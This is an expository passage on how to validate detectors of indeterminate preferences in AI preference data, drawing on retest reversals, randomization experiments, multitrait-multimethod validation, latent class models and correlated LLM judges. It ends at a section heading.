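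Nielsen and Rigotti report that 87% and 78% of the relevant strict preferences around flagged pairs went in the direction the theory allows. These figures offer little reassurance because the shares were slightly higher, at 89% and 79%, for pairs that people had ranked exactly the same.

The check can't separate indifference from indeterminacy, because an indifferent user should not prefer B to A+ either. The two differ in how often people still have no preference after a small improvement, but the check counts only strict preferences and so leaves those answers out. It does count against people having used "I don't know" at random. An evaluator could therefore use it to reject a detector whose flags are scattered at random, but not to show that the remaining flags mark indeterminate preferences.

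### Blaming another axiom

When someone's answers break the rules for complete preferences, at least one of the assumptions is false of that person, but the false one may not be completeness. Convexity is the easiest to deny. Suppose a participant treats anything close to the bet in value as equal to it. They rate a toss between L and a 55% lottery as about equal to the lottery, and do the same for R, but they can see that a 52.5% chance is worse than 55%. This person always has a ranking or a tie, so their preferences are complete, yet they still report the two ranges from 45% to 55%. Economists call this thick indifference. *The random thickness of indifference* (Duffy and Smith, 2024) studies it by having people judge which of two lines is longer, a task much like comparing shapes.

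The fourth step of the proof requires people to judge a mixture of lotteries by its overall chance of winning, and someone may also break the rules by failing to do this. Halevy and colleagues report further analyses that count against this explanation and two others, unstable preferences and a liking for unknown odds.

Halevy and colleagues blame completeness mainly because dropping it lets them keep the other axioms, including full transitivity. Under Bewley's theory, the four ends of a participant's two ranges should average 50%. In rounds with a range, 51% of the averages were within one percentage point of that. The narrower class of complete preferences requires the upper ends to add up to at most 100%, but they added up to 126% on average. The argument from fit and simplicity is reasonable, though anyone who set the sliders evenly around the middle would also average 50%. Halevy and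 colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was not designed to test a particular theory of incomplete preferences.

If some of the violations have another cause, the detector's score also becomes uncertain. In the example of 60 confirmed cases, suppose 20 were really people with thick indifference. The detector flagged 48 of the 60, but its sensitivity on the 40 true cases could be anywhere from 70% to 100%, depending on which 12 it missed.

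### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain tastes

Even if choices in the shape task violate completeness, the task measures a different kind of indeterminacy from the one in the care home example. Every participant wanted to bet on the larger shape, and measuring the shapes with a ruler would have settled which one that was. Halevy and colleagues chose the task because it leaves imprecise beliefs as the only source of difficulty. But the user choosing a care home may know every relevant fact about A and B and still not know how much weight to give nearness relative to staffing.

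The proof does not apply to the choice between homes either. It works because exactly one of the two bets wins, so choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives a known 50% chance of the prize. A coin toss between home A and home B gives the user one home or the other, and nobody knows in advance what that is worth to the user.

Some evidence suggests that people choose differently when they are uncertain about their tastes. When Cettolin and Riedl offered a choice between a certain payment and a gamble with known odds, participants could be unsure only about their own attitude to risk, and hardly anyone repeated the indifferent answer. But Halevy and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which the odds were also known and many people reported wide ranges, which could come from either incomplete or convex preferences.

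Menus are therefore a better way to get partial labels for choices like the care homes. The assistant could ask the user which homes they would accept from A and B, and later which they would accept from A, B and A+. A user who accepts both A and B the first time, but only B and not A the second time, can be labelled "indeterminate" if their preferences are transitive and did not change between the two questions.

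## Asking the same question again

Asking one question twice is simpler than the menu test, which relies on two related questions. The assistant asks the user to choose between homes A and B on Monday, asks again on Thursday, and records whether the answer has changed. This needs no lotteries, urns or improved versions of A, so it is probably the easiest way to check a detector.

Someone with a settled preference should give the same answer when asked the same question twice, while someone without one may pick A on one day and B on another. If the detector works, answers should reverse more often for the pairs it flags. This assumes that people with settled preferences rarely answer by mistake, that nothing else leads undecided people to repeat their first answer, and that nobody's preference changes between the two days.

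The detector from the first section flags 80 of 100 indeterminate choices and 90 of 900 settled ones. If undecided users choose at random, and so reverse half the time, while everyone else reverses 18% of the time, answers will reverse in 33% of the flagged pairs and 19% of the others. An evaluator who knew the 18% could work back from the 33% to the detector's precision, 47%. A guess of 10% would give a precision of 58%, and a guess of 25% would give 32%. If settled answers reversed 33% of the time in the flagged pairs, there might be no indeterminate preferences among them. The evaluator can't estimate the reversal rate for flagged settled answers from the unflagged pairs, because many detectors are more likely to flag close calls, and settled answers probably reverse more often when the options are close.

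### How often two answers agree

Suppose a user picks A with probability p each time, and the first answer doesn't influence the second. They pick A twice with probability p² and B twice with probability (1 − p)², so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

The two answers match 100% of the time for someone who always picks the same home, 82% for someone who picks one home 90% of the time, and 50% for someone who chooses by tossing a coin. Even in the ideal case, a single retest detects only half of the people who toss a coin.

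Now suppose an evaluator retests many pairs and finds 68% agreement. Perhaps every user has a preference and follows it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or perhaps a share q of the pairs are coin tosses, and in the rest users follow their preference 90% of the time. Then

0.5q + 0.82(1 − q) = 0.68

q = 0.14 / 0.32 = 0.44.

So a 68% agreement rate is consistent with no indeterminate pairs, but also with 44% of pairs being indeterminate. If people with settled preferences never answered by mistake, the indeterminate share would be 2 × (1 − 0.68), or 64%, the highest share this agreement rate allows.

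Asking a third time does not help. The chance that all three answers match is

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p),

which depends on p(1 − p), just as the agreement between two answers does. The average of p(1 − p) is 0.16 in both populations, so all three answers match in 52% of pairs in both.

With four answers, a new term appears:

p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴ = 1 − 4p(1 − p) + 2[p(1 − p)]².

The average of the squared term depends on how much p varies from pair to pair, and that is where the two populations differ.

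| Four answers to the same question | Every pair at p = 0.8 | 44% coin tosses, the rest at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| Three to one | 43.5% | 38.5% |
| Two to two | 15.4% | 19.1% |

An evaluator who only records whether all four answers match would need roughly 12,000 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing 41.1% from 42.4% at the 5% significance level. Counting the even splits reduces that to about 750.

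But a third population would still mislead this evaluator. If users choose one option 60% of the time in half of the pairs and 91% of the time in the other half, the results are almost exactly those in the last column, even though every user has a preference. More repetitions would eventually distinguish a weak preference from a 50-50 split, but few people would answer a question about their parent's care ten times. Even an exact 50-50 split would not show that a preference is indeterminate, because an indifferent user might also choose at random.

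### Voters with opinions and voters without

Political scientists have long argued over these two readings of unstable answers. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

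Answers from 1956 predicted those from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If opinions had drifted between interviews, the older answers should have predicted less well. Converse proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people hold a fixed opinion and the rest give random answers, or non-attitudes. The model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of people had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse suggested that a small third group had really changed their minds.

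By the formula, agreement of 13 in 20 means that 70% of people answer at random, if the others always answer consistently. The same agreement would result if everyone had an opinion and reported it correctly 77% of the time. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued for something close to the second explanation. He estimated that vague questions and answer categories explained nearly all of the inconsistency.

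The model's good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The model treats people who switched sides between the first two interviews as guessing, so one of its predictions is that their second answers should not predict their third (Smith 1981, *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute). When there are only two sides, the same prediction follows if everyone has an opinion but sometimes misreports it. Someone who gives answer A with a fixed probability is as likely to answer A and then B as B and then A, so the order doesn't help predict the third answer. If the prediction holds, it can therefore be evidence against real changes of mind, but not against misreporting.

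Converse had better evidence from people who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers to the standard questions on that issue were much steadier than other respondents' answers, and almost as steady as party loyalty. If the wording alone caused the instability, these people's answers should have varied too. Achen could fairly reply that a question is less vague to someone who has thought about the subject, but then the instability depends on the person as well as the question. Smith thinks the black-and-white model draws too sharp a line, because people's views range continuously from none at all, through weak and confused ones, to firm opinions.

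### Varying the answer on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, found that many people change their answers knowingly. They asked 80 students to choose between lotteries with known odds. In one part, each of ten pairs of lotteries appeared three times in the same form, without warning and with other questions in between. In a later part, seven of the pairs appeared three times in a row, and the students knew about the repetition in advance. Only one of these choices counted for payment, so students could not build a portfolio by varying their answers.

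| Pairs of lotteries | Gave different answers, spaced repeats | Gave different answers, repeats in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One pays at least as much on every roll of the die | 0–6% per pair | 0% |
| One is clearly better | 0–3% per pair | 1–6% per pair |
| No obvious winner | 39–51% per pair | 33–48% per pair |
| At least one pair of any kind | 90% | 71% |

Students are unlikely to have forgotten an answer they gave seconds earlier, or to have changed their tastes since. When asked afterwards why they had varied their answers to consecutive repeats, 79% gave reasons that showed they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In one further round for each pair, students could pay about five cents to choose by coin flip, and 29% did so at least once.

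The results are encouraging for retests in one respect, because more students varied their answers when each option had something in its favour, and closeness in value could not explain this. In one pair of lotteries, the average payoffs differed by only half a token (2.5 cents), but one lottery never paid less than the other, and 6% of students varied their answers over spaced repeats. In another pair, the averages differed by 7.25 tokens but neither lottery was the obvious choice, and 39% varied their answers.

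Even so, as with the bets on shapes, people who randomize on purpose may lack a preference or may just like mixtures. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) accepts both interpretations and adds that people's answers also vary because their preferences change or they make mistakes. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to stochastic choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences.

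The 2022 overview also describes an experiment in which people made each choice 20 times. Those who mixed their answers in one kind of task tended to do so in others, while some people always picked the same option. A detector could therefore do well on a retest by identifying people who tend to mix. To rule this out, the evaluator should compare flagged and unflagged pairs from the same user.

### Repeated answers in AI preference data

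The 68% in the worked example comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past queries. The chatbot had access to personal facts about them when it wrote one answer but not the other. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs.

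| Strength of the first preference | Same answer preferred again | If every pair has a preference, how often people follow it | Largest possible share of coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 71% | 83% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 85% | 52% |
| All pairs | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 80% | 64% |

The last two columns use the agreement formula, which fits only roughly here because people could also call the two answers "about the same" the second time. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 79%, even if the comparisons were independent, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. Even so, people who had called one answer much better failed to prefer it again about a quarter of the time.

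Because slight preferences were unstable, the paper evaluated its models only on the strong ones. That is a sensible way to get clean data for predicting preferences, but it removes the cases a detector of indeterminate preferences should find.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeats in two existing datasets of human ratings from 0 to 100. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful requests are. There they found 281 cases in which the same person had rated two differently worded requests with the same meaning, and the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of them. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

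Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical but the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These cases don't give a reversal rate, because nobody counted the identical exchanges that people rated consistently.

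The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by their own reading of the content, and one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They called inconsistent ratings of a greeting non-attitudes because a greeting gives people nothing to prefer. In another case, someone gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model a rating of 87 and then 54. They called that preference constructed because the answer could seem balanced or evasive. These are reasonable guesses, but they can't serve as independent labels. A detector that had learned to flag greetings would match many of them.

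### Undecided people who repeat themselves

The user might pick home A on Thursday only because they remember picking it on Monday. They might have a habit of taking the first option on the list, or they might choose the nearer place whenever they are torn, like the simulated people in Flanigan and Si's study who resolved every conflict by their top priority. In each case p is 1, so repeating the question will not reveal the indecision, however many times it is asked.

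Suppose 60 of 100 undecided users follow such a rule and 40 toss a coin. Another 900 users have settled preferences that they follow 95% of the time. On a retest, about 20 of the undecided users and 86 of the others reverse their answers. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 undecided users, but if reversals were used as the labels, its precision would be 20% and its sensitivity 19%.

Real people may be this steady. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked 175 students to choose between a 70% chance of ¥24 and a 25% chance of ¥80. Each student made this choice nine times, with other questions in between. In a separate task, the students compared each bet with various sums of money. For each comparison, they could pay ¥0.10 to choose or let a computer pick at random for free. The sums at which a student let the computer pick form a range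 around the value of the bet. If the ranges for the two bets overlap, the theory of incomplete preferences that Shi and colleagues tested implies that the student can't rank the bets and may switch between them.

The ranges overlapped for 56 students, but 28 of these picked the same bet all nine times. Someone choosing by tossing a fair coin would do that once in 256 attempts. Among the 119 students whose ranges did not overlap, 60 switched at least once. About half of each group switched, so overlapping ranges did not predict reversals. The consistent students may have had a rule for breaking ties, or the ranges may be a poor guide to whether someone can rank two bets, but the choices alone don't show which.

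### People with preferences who change their answers

False alarms can come from careful people as well as inattentive ones. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 surveys in which a total of 9,472 people chose between pairs of profiles, such as those of political candidates, that differed in several ways. When the same pair came up again moments later, people made the same choice only about 75% of the time, and even highly attentive people made many errors.

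Clayton and colleagues assume that everyone prefers one of the two profiles but sometimes reports the other. Under that assumption, the formula gives an error rate of about 15% per answer. But the same 75% agreement would occur if nobody made errors and half of the choices were coin tosses. An evaluator who used 15% as the error rate for settled preferences would be assuming that none of these choices were indeterminate.

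People can also learn what they want by answering. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) gave 308 people the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback, and let them put off a choice at a small expected cost. In the final round, 57.5% made choices that fitted a single strict ranking, nearly twice the share in the first round. Some of the earlier reversals may have come from people who were still working out their preferences. But people who started without a preference could also have become consistent by getting used to an arbitrary pick, and by the fifth round their choices would look the same as those of people who had learned what they wanted. Indifference also explains some of the reversals. About a quarter of participants maximized utility throughout, and around half of these treated at least two lotteries as equally good.

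Finally, the user may change their mind. If they choose home A on Monday, visit home B on Wednesday and like the nurses, and then choose B on Thursday, both answers are honest reports of a preference that was settled at the time.

### Spacing, disguise and small changes

Longer gaps between questions reduce the effect of memory but leave more time for real change, so it helps to use several gaps. The evaluator could ask some users again after three days, some after one month and some after two. Memory of the first answer should fade early, while changes of mind should keep accumulating. If agreement keeps falling between one month and two, that would suggest real change. If it holds steady, as it did in Converse's survey, the remaining reversals probably come from noise or indecision. The assistant can also ask whether the user has learned anything new about the homes since last time.

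Disguising the repeated question makes it harder to answer from memory. Shi and colleagues put other choices between the repetitions and varied which bet appeared on the left. The assistant could list B first on Thursday and ask about other matters in between. But disguising the question too heavily can change it, which is also a risk with the reworded requests in PluriHarms. If Monday's description mentions "a ten-minute drive" and Thursday's mentions "regular visits", a user with a settled preference may give different answers because the second description reminded them of something.

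The evaluator can also improve the rejected home slightly before asking again. Suppose the user picked B over A on Monday, and on Thursday chooses between B and A+, a slightly improved A. An indifferent user should always switch to A+. A user who draws a weight at random between 0.4 and 0.7 for each choice switches 52% of the time, and one with an exact weight of 0.5 and no noise never does. Noise can still make these last two users hard to tell apart, because a user with an exact weight of 0.5 who makes errors at the Bradley-Terry rate would switch 43% of the time. Improving the home also gives users a reason to think again instead of repeating Monday's answer.

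Repeating pairs with an obvious answer, such as A against home D, helps identify people who are not reading carefully, but it understates the noise in harder choices. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, students almost never changed their answers on easy pairs, whether or not they did on hard ones.

Throwing out everyone who looks inconsistent is also risky. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half, and dropping inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Part of that gap may come from the rating scale itself, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, but the annotators who remain are still not a random sample.

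A better way to measure noise would be to copy Converse's check on people who raised an issue themselves. Some users will have said, long before the assistant asked, that daily visits matter most to them. Their preference between A and B is very likely settled, so their reversals on that pair show how often settled answers change.

Suppose these users reverse 12% of the time, and answers to flagged pairs reverse 33% of the time. If undecided users toss a coin, the share of flagged pairs that are indeterminate is

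(0.33 − 0.12) / (0.50 − 0.12) = 55%.

This estimate is too high if other users with settled preferences answer less consistently than the ones who spoke up, which seems likely. It is too low if some undecided users always choose the nearer home.

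## Agreement between independent signals

A retest won't detect indecision in a user who picks the nearer of two homes every time. But that user might still ask to wait a week, take a long time to reply, or say "I can't choose" if the assistant offers that answer. An evaluator can collect several such signals and check whether they point to the same choices.

| Signal | What the evaluator records | Another possible cause |
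|---|---|---|
| Stated "don't know" | the user declines to rank the homes | reluctance to admit a preference |
| Deferral | the user puts off the decision, perhaps at a cost | waiting to hear from a sister |
| Randomization | the user lets chance pick | a liking for mixtures |
| Response time | how long the user takes to answer | a long description |
| Reversal | a different answer on another occasion | carelessness, or a weak preference |
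| Reported confidence | how sure the user claims to be | too little information about the homes |

An assistant that talks with the user can also look for signs of indecision in the user's wording. Flanigan and Si coded interviews for hedging, self-correction and back-and-forth reasoning as such signs.

Each signal is a weak detector, but agreement between two signals can be much stronger evidence than a flag from one. Suppose two detectors each flag 80 of 100 indeterminate choices and 90 of 900 settled ones, so that a flag from either is correct 47% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both flag 64 of the indeterminate choices and only 9 of the settled ones, and a double flag is correct 88% of the time. If they make exactly the same errors, a double flag is still correct only 47% of the time. The evaluator therefore needs signals that go wrong for different reasons.

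### Traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) is the classic treatment of this problem. Its premise is that every test score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "agree" for every item. To separate these explanations, an investigator has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

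In their made-up example, two methods of measuring trait A correlate 0.57, which counts as convergent evidence because it is well above zero. Discriminant evidence comes from three further comparisons. The 0.57 has to exceed the 0.22 correlation between trait A measured by one method and trait B measured by the other, which have neither trait nor method in common. It also has to exceed the 0.51 correlation between traits A and B measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should be related to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the investigator uses.

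Real tests often fail these requirements. In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated 0.64 in interviews, but much of that correlation probably came from the interview method rather than from a general attitude to authority. When the investigators also measured both attitudes with a checklist, attitude to one's father correlated 0.40 across the two methods, and attitude to one's boss correlated −0.10. Tests can also fail because they correlate too strongly with tests of other traits. Parts of a "social intelligence" test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with each other, but 0.29 to 0.40 with parts of a general mental test that used a different format.

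Signals of indeterminate preferences may agree because they both measure some other trait, and the most troublesome such trait is closeness in value. Suppose users' "can't say" answers correlate 0.45 with reversals on a retest, but their ratings of how close the options are in value correlate 0.50 with those reversals. Reversals would then be at least as good a measure of close calls as of indeterminacy, and the 0.45 correlation would be weak evidence that the "can't say" answers detect indeterminacy.

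Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Asking "how sure are you?" and "how confident do you feel?" in the same chat is nearly the same measurement repeated, so agreement between the answers is mainly evidence of reliability.

### Estimating error rates without labels

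If the signals really are independent, an evaluator can work out each one's error rates from their pattern of agreement alone, without labels. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) traces this approach back at least to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene on the errors of raters.

Take three yes-or-no detectors. Let q be the share of choices that are indeterminate, and let detector 1 have sensitivity s₁ and false-alarm rate a₁, and so on. Suppose that, among indeterminate choices, one detector's verdict tells you nothing about the others' verdicts, and that the same holds among settled choices. This assumption is called conditional independence. The share of choices that detectors 1 and 2 flag and detector 3 does not is then

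q × s₁ × s₂ × (1 − s₃) + (1 − q) × a₁ × a₂ × (1 − a₃)

There are eight possible patterns of verdicts. Their shares add up to 100%, so seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: q, three sensitivities and three false-alarm rates.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, worked out the solution in closed form. Let c₁₂ be the covariance of detectors 1 and 2, which is how much more often they both flag a choice than they would if they were unrelated. Under conditional independence,

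c₁₂ = q(1 − q)(s₁ − a₁)(s₂ − a₂)

The detectors agree more than chance only because each responds to the same hidden state. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the other two detectors:

C₁ = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = q(1 − q)(s₁ − a₁)²

Finding q takes a three-way version of the covariance, t, which measures how far all three detectors depart from their average flag rates together. Dividing t by the square root of c₁₂ × c₁₃ × c₂₃ gives a number V that depends only on q:

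V = (1 − 2q) / √(q(1 − q))

If V is positive, q = ½ − √(¼ − 1/(4 + V²)). If it is negative, the minus sign before the root becomes a plus. With F₁ for the share of choices that detector 1 flags, its error rates are

s₁ = F₁ + √(C₁(1 − q)/q)

a₁ = F₁ − √(C₁q/(1 − q))

Two detectors are not enough in a single population, because they give three free frequencies for five unknowns. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six of each. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) credits this design to Hui and Walter (1980). An evaluator could run the same two detectors on two populations, such as care home choices and hotel bookings.

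*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists three conditions for the method. The two populations must differ in prevalence, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must be conditionally independent. If the prevalences were equal, the second population would only repeat the information from the first, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very badly even when the prevalences are similar.

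### When the hidden state is difficulty

Suppose an evaluator runs three detectors on 1,000 choices. One uses response time, one uses reported confidence and one uses reversals.

| Detectors that flag the choice | Number of choices |
|---|---|
| all three | 205 |
| exactly two | 170 |
| exactly one | 184 |
| none | 441 |

Each detector flags 38% of the choices, and each pair jointly flags 26.2%. Each covariance is therefore 0.262 − 0.38² = 0.1176. The three-way term t is 0.0165, so V is 0.41 and q is 40%. The formulas then give every detector a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 90% specificity. The evaluator reports these figures, which would be a good result.

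All three detectors respond to difficulty. They flag 80% of difficult choices and 10% of easy ones. Difficult choices make up 40% of the total, but only a quarter of them are indeterminate. The rest are hard for some other reason. For instance, a user may care most about staffing but need ten minutes to find the staffing figures in two brochures.

| | Reported by the evaluator | True for indeterminacy |
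|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 67% |
| Precision of a flag | 84% | 21% |

Of the 900 settled choices, 300 are difficult and 600 are easy. Each detector flags 240 of the difficult ones and 60 of the easy ones, giving 300 false alarms alongside 80 correct flags.

The calculation correctly found two groups of choices within which the verdicts are independent, but the evaluator chose to call one of them "indeterminate". The verdicts are not independent within the groups that matter. If the detectors' errors on the 900 settled choices were independent, about 33 of those choices would be wrongly flagged by all three detectors. The actual number is 154.

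With three detectors, you can't detect the problem from the data, because seven unknowns can fit seven frequencies exactly. Pepe and Janes note that four or more tests allow some modelling of the dependence, but other researchers have found that you usually can't tell from the data which form the dependence takes. In this example, a fourth detector of difficulty would make matters worse, because the two-group model would fit all four perfectly and look better supported. The two-population design also fails. If 10% of hotel bookings are difficult and a quarter of those are indeterminate, it gives prevalences of 40% for care homes and 10% for hotels, when the true figures are 10% and 2.5%.

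Pepe and Janes met this problem in medical data when they applied the method to three hearing tests on 666 subjects for whom they also had a gold standard. The method estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, when the true figure was 42%, and it made all three tests look more accurate than they were. The results also suggested counting a case as impaired if two or more tests were positive. The model gave such cases at least a 78% chance of impairment, but the rule wrongly flagged 42% of unimpaired cases and missed 30% of impaired ones when checked against the gold standard.

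*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence between tests usually causes little bias when the shared influence is moderate. For example, suppose the detectors flag 80% of indeterminate choices, 20% of difficult settled ones and 10% of easy ones. The method then estimates a prevalence of 11%, a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 87%, close to the true values of 10%, 80% and 87%. The bias is greatest when a two-valued factor strongly affects every test, as difficulty does in the first version of the example. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often each signal appears on choices that are difficult but settled.

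*Modeling Conditional Dependence Between Diagnostic Tests Due To Multiple Latent Variables* (Dendukuri, Hadgu and Wang) describes a more realistic structure, in which each test measures an intermediate condition that reflects the disease. Similarly, response time may measure effort, which may be related to indeterminacy. Such a model still needs at least one signal that differs between difficult settled choices and indeterminate ones.

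### Several language models are not several signals

A developer might hope to get independent detectors cheaply by asking several language models whether a user seems undecided. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

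effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With k = 9 judges and a correlation of r = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 2.5.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by the same model carried only as much information as one to two independent ratings. A statistical model that treated the ratings as independent underestimated the error rates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* makes no assumption about how the models' errors are related, because the models share training data and benchmarks, so it can give only a range for each error rate.

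### Flags and reversals on the same gambles

The most cited evidence that signals of incomplete preferences agree comes from Nielsen and Rigotti. For each comparison of gambles, they calculated the share of participants who answered "I don't know" and the share who stated a strict preference when they were free not to, but chose the other gamble when forced to choose. The correlation between the two shares was 0.83 across the 24 comparisons with the even reference gamble and 0.80 across those with the lopsided one.

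These correlations are high, but they are calculated across questions. A reversal counts only if the participant first stated a strict preference, so nobody can both flag a comparison and reverse it. The correlation therefore links some people's flags to other people's reversals. Suppose 5% of people flag a hard comparison and 35% reverse it, while 1% flag an easy comparison and 5% reverse it. The two rates rise together, even if the people who flag are no more prone to reversals than anyone else.

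The result shows that the flags are not random clicks and that some comparisons are harder than others for many people, but a detector of hard or close comparisons would produce the same correlation. To validate a detector that has to judge one user's preference between two particular homes, the evaluator needs evidence that flags and reversals are linked within individual people. The nearest figure in the paper is that 94% of those who ever flagged a comparison also reversed at least once, compared with 95% of all participants. These percentages show no link, but they are a poor test because almost everyone reversed a choice over so many comparisons. Comparing each person's number of reversals with their flags would be more informative.

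Response times add little. Participants took 8.84 seconds on average to state a strict preference, 9.73 to call two gambles equal and 10.49 to answer "I don't know". "I don't know" was the slowest answer, as expected, but its difference from strict preference could be due to chance (p = 0.076). When the same people had to choose, they took 7.68 seconds over the comparisons they had been unable to rank and 7.59 over those they had ranked. That 0.09-second difference is too small to be useful to an assistant that times its users' forced choices.

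### Confidence and chosen odds

In *Measuring decision confidence*, Arts, Ong and Qiu (2024) compared signals from the same person. Their 498 participants chose between a lottery, with equal chances of €9 and €1, and each of 13 sure payments from nothing to €10. For each pair, participants also set the probability of receiving the lottery and said how confident they were, from "surely" the lottery to "surely" the payment. In the second of two experiments, participants gave these answers in sessions at least a week apart. The median correlation between a person's chosen probabilities and their stated confidence was between 0.86 and 0.89.

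A strong correlation between stated confidence and chosen probabilities doesn't show that the two signals agree about where a person is unsure. Both scales run from one option to the other, so they record which option the person prefers as well as how sure they are. Suppose someone is sure of the lottery for the six lowest payments, says "probably the payment" for the next four and is sure of the payment for the last three. They set the probability of the lottery at 100%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% for the first six and at zero for the rest. This person never randomizes where they are unsure, yet the rank correlation between the two scales is 0.88. If the evaluator records only whether the person randomized and whether they were unsure, the correlation is −0.44.

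So the evaluator should fold each scale at its midpoint before comparing them. Some of the other results from Arts and colleagues come closer to this. In the second experiment, 88% of the confidence statements were less than sure near the payments at which people switched from the lottery to the payment, compared with 41% elsewhere. Of the chosen probabilities, 67% were between 10% and 90% near those payments, compared with 33% elsewhere. Both signals become more common in the same region, but the two options are also closest in value there, so a person with an exact but faint preference could produce the same pattern.

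Both signals also respond to complexity. When the lottery had four possible outcomes instead of two, with the same average payoff, the range over which people were less than sure grew from €3.15 to €3.58, and the range over which they randomized grew slightly, from €3.03 to €3.19. Both ranges were narrower for people who had practised with the complex lottery than for people who had not. Arts and colleagues reasonably take these shifts as evidence that chosen probabilities track confidence. For someone validating a detector of indeterminate preferences, the shifts are also a warning that two signals can agree because both respond to the difficulty of the calculation.

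The methods were not fully independent even when used a week apart. People who set probabilities in the first session randomized in 34% of choices, compared with 41% or 45% for those who had already answered questions about confidence.

### Paying to randomize

In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Qiu and Ong (2017) tried to separate indecision from exact ties. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide €20 and the other accepts the division or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When the offer is low, the responder's interest in money conflicts with their dislike of unfairness, much as nearness conflicts with staffing in the care home example. The 50 responders first accepted or rejected each possible offer. They then set a probability of accepting each one and said how much they would pay to use that probability instead of their first answer.

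Of the 50 responders, 46 (92%) randomized at least once, and those 46 randomized on about half the offers. Of the 31 who had randomized on the offer selected for the payment question, 20 were willing to pay to randomize, compared with one of the other 19. All seven people who had set a probability between 40% and 60% were willing to pay, at a median price of €1. Indifference is a poor explanation for these results, because an indifferent person has no reason to pay for a mixture of two equally good options.

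The paper explains the payments with two "selves". Suppose the money-minded self values accepting at 1 and rejecting at 0, and the fairness-minded self values accepting at 0.2 and rejecting at 0.8. A cautious person judges each option by the less satisfied self. Accepting is then worth 0.2 and rejecting is worth 0, but an even mixture is worth 0.5 because it gives both selves 0.5.

This rule gives every option a single number, so a person who follows it behaves as if their preferences were complete. Their conflict makes them prefer mixtures, and their payments are evidence of that preference. Cettolin and Riedl took a refusal to pay for the random device as the sign of incomplete preferences, but in Qiu and Ong's experiment the indecisive people are the ones who would pay. An evaluator who used both tests on the same user would get opposite verdicts, because the tests rest on different theories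 of what undecided people do. Neither experiment tested those theories.

Decision times were a clearer signal in the ultimatum game than in the gambles. Responders took a median of 15 to 16 seconds to set a probability of 0% or 100%, and 19 to 21 seconds to set anything in between. Setting a slider to 40% may take longer than pushing it to one end, but people were also slowest on the middling offers when they simply accepted or rejected. Responders found those offers the hardest to decide about, and accepting and rejecting were probably closest in value there.

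### From 10% to 87%

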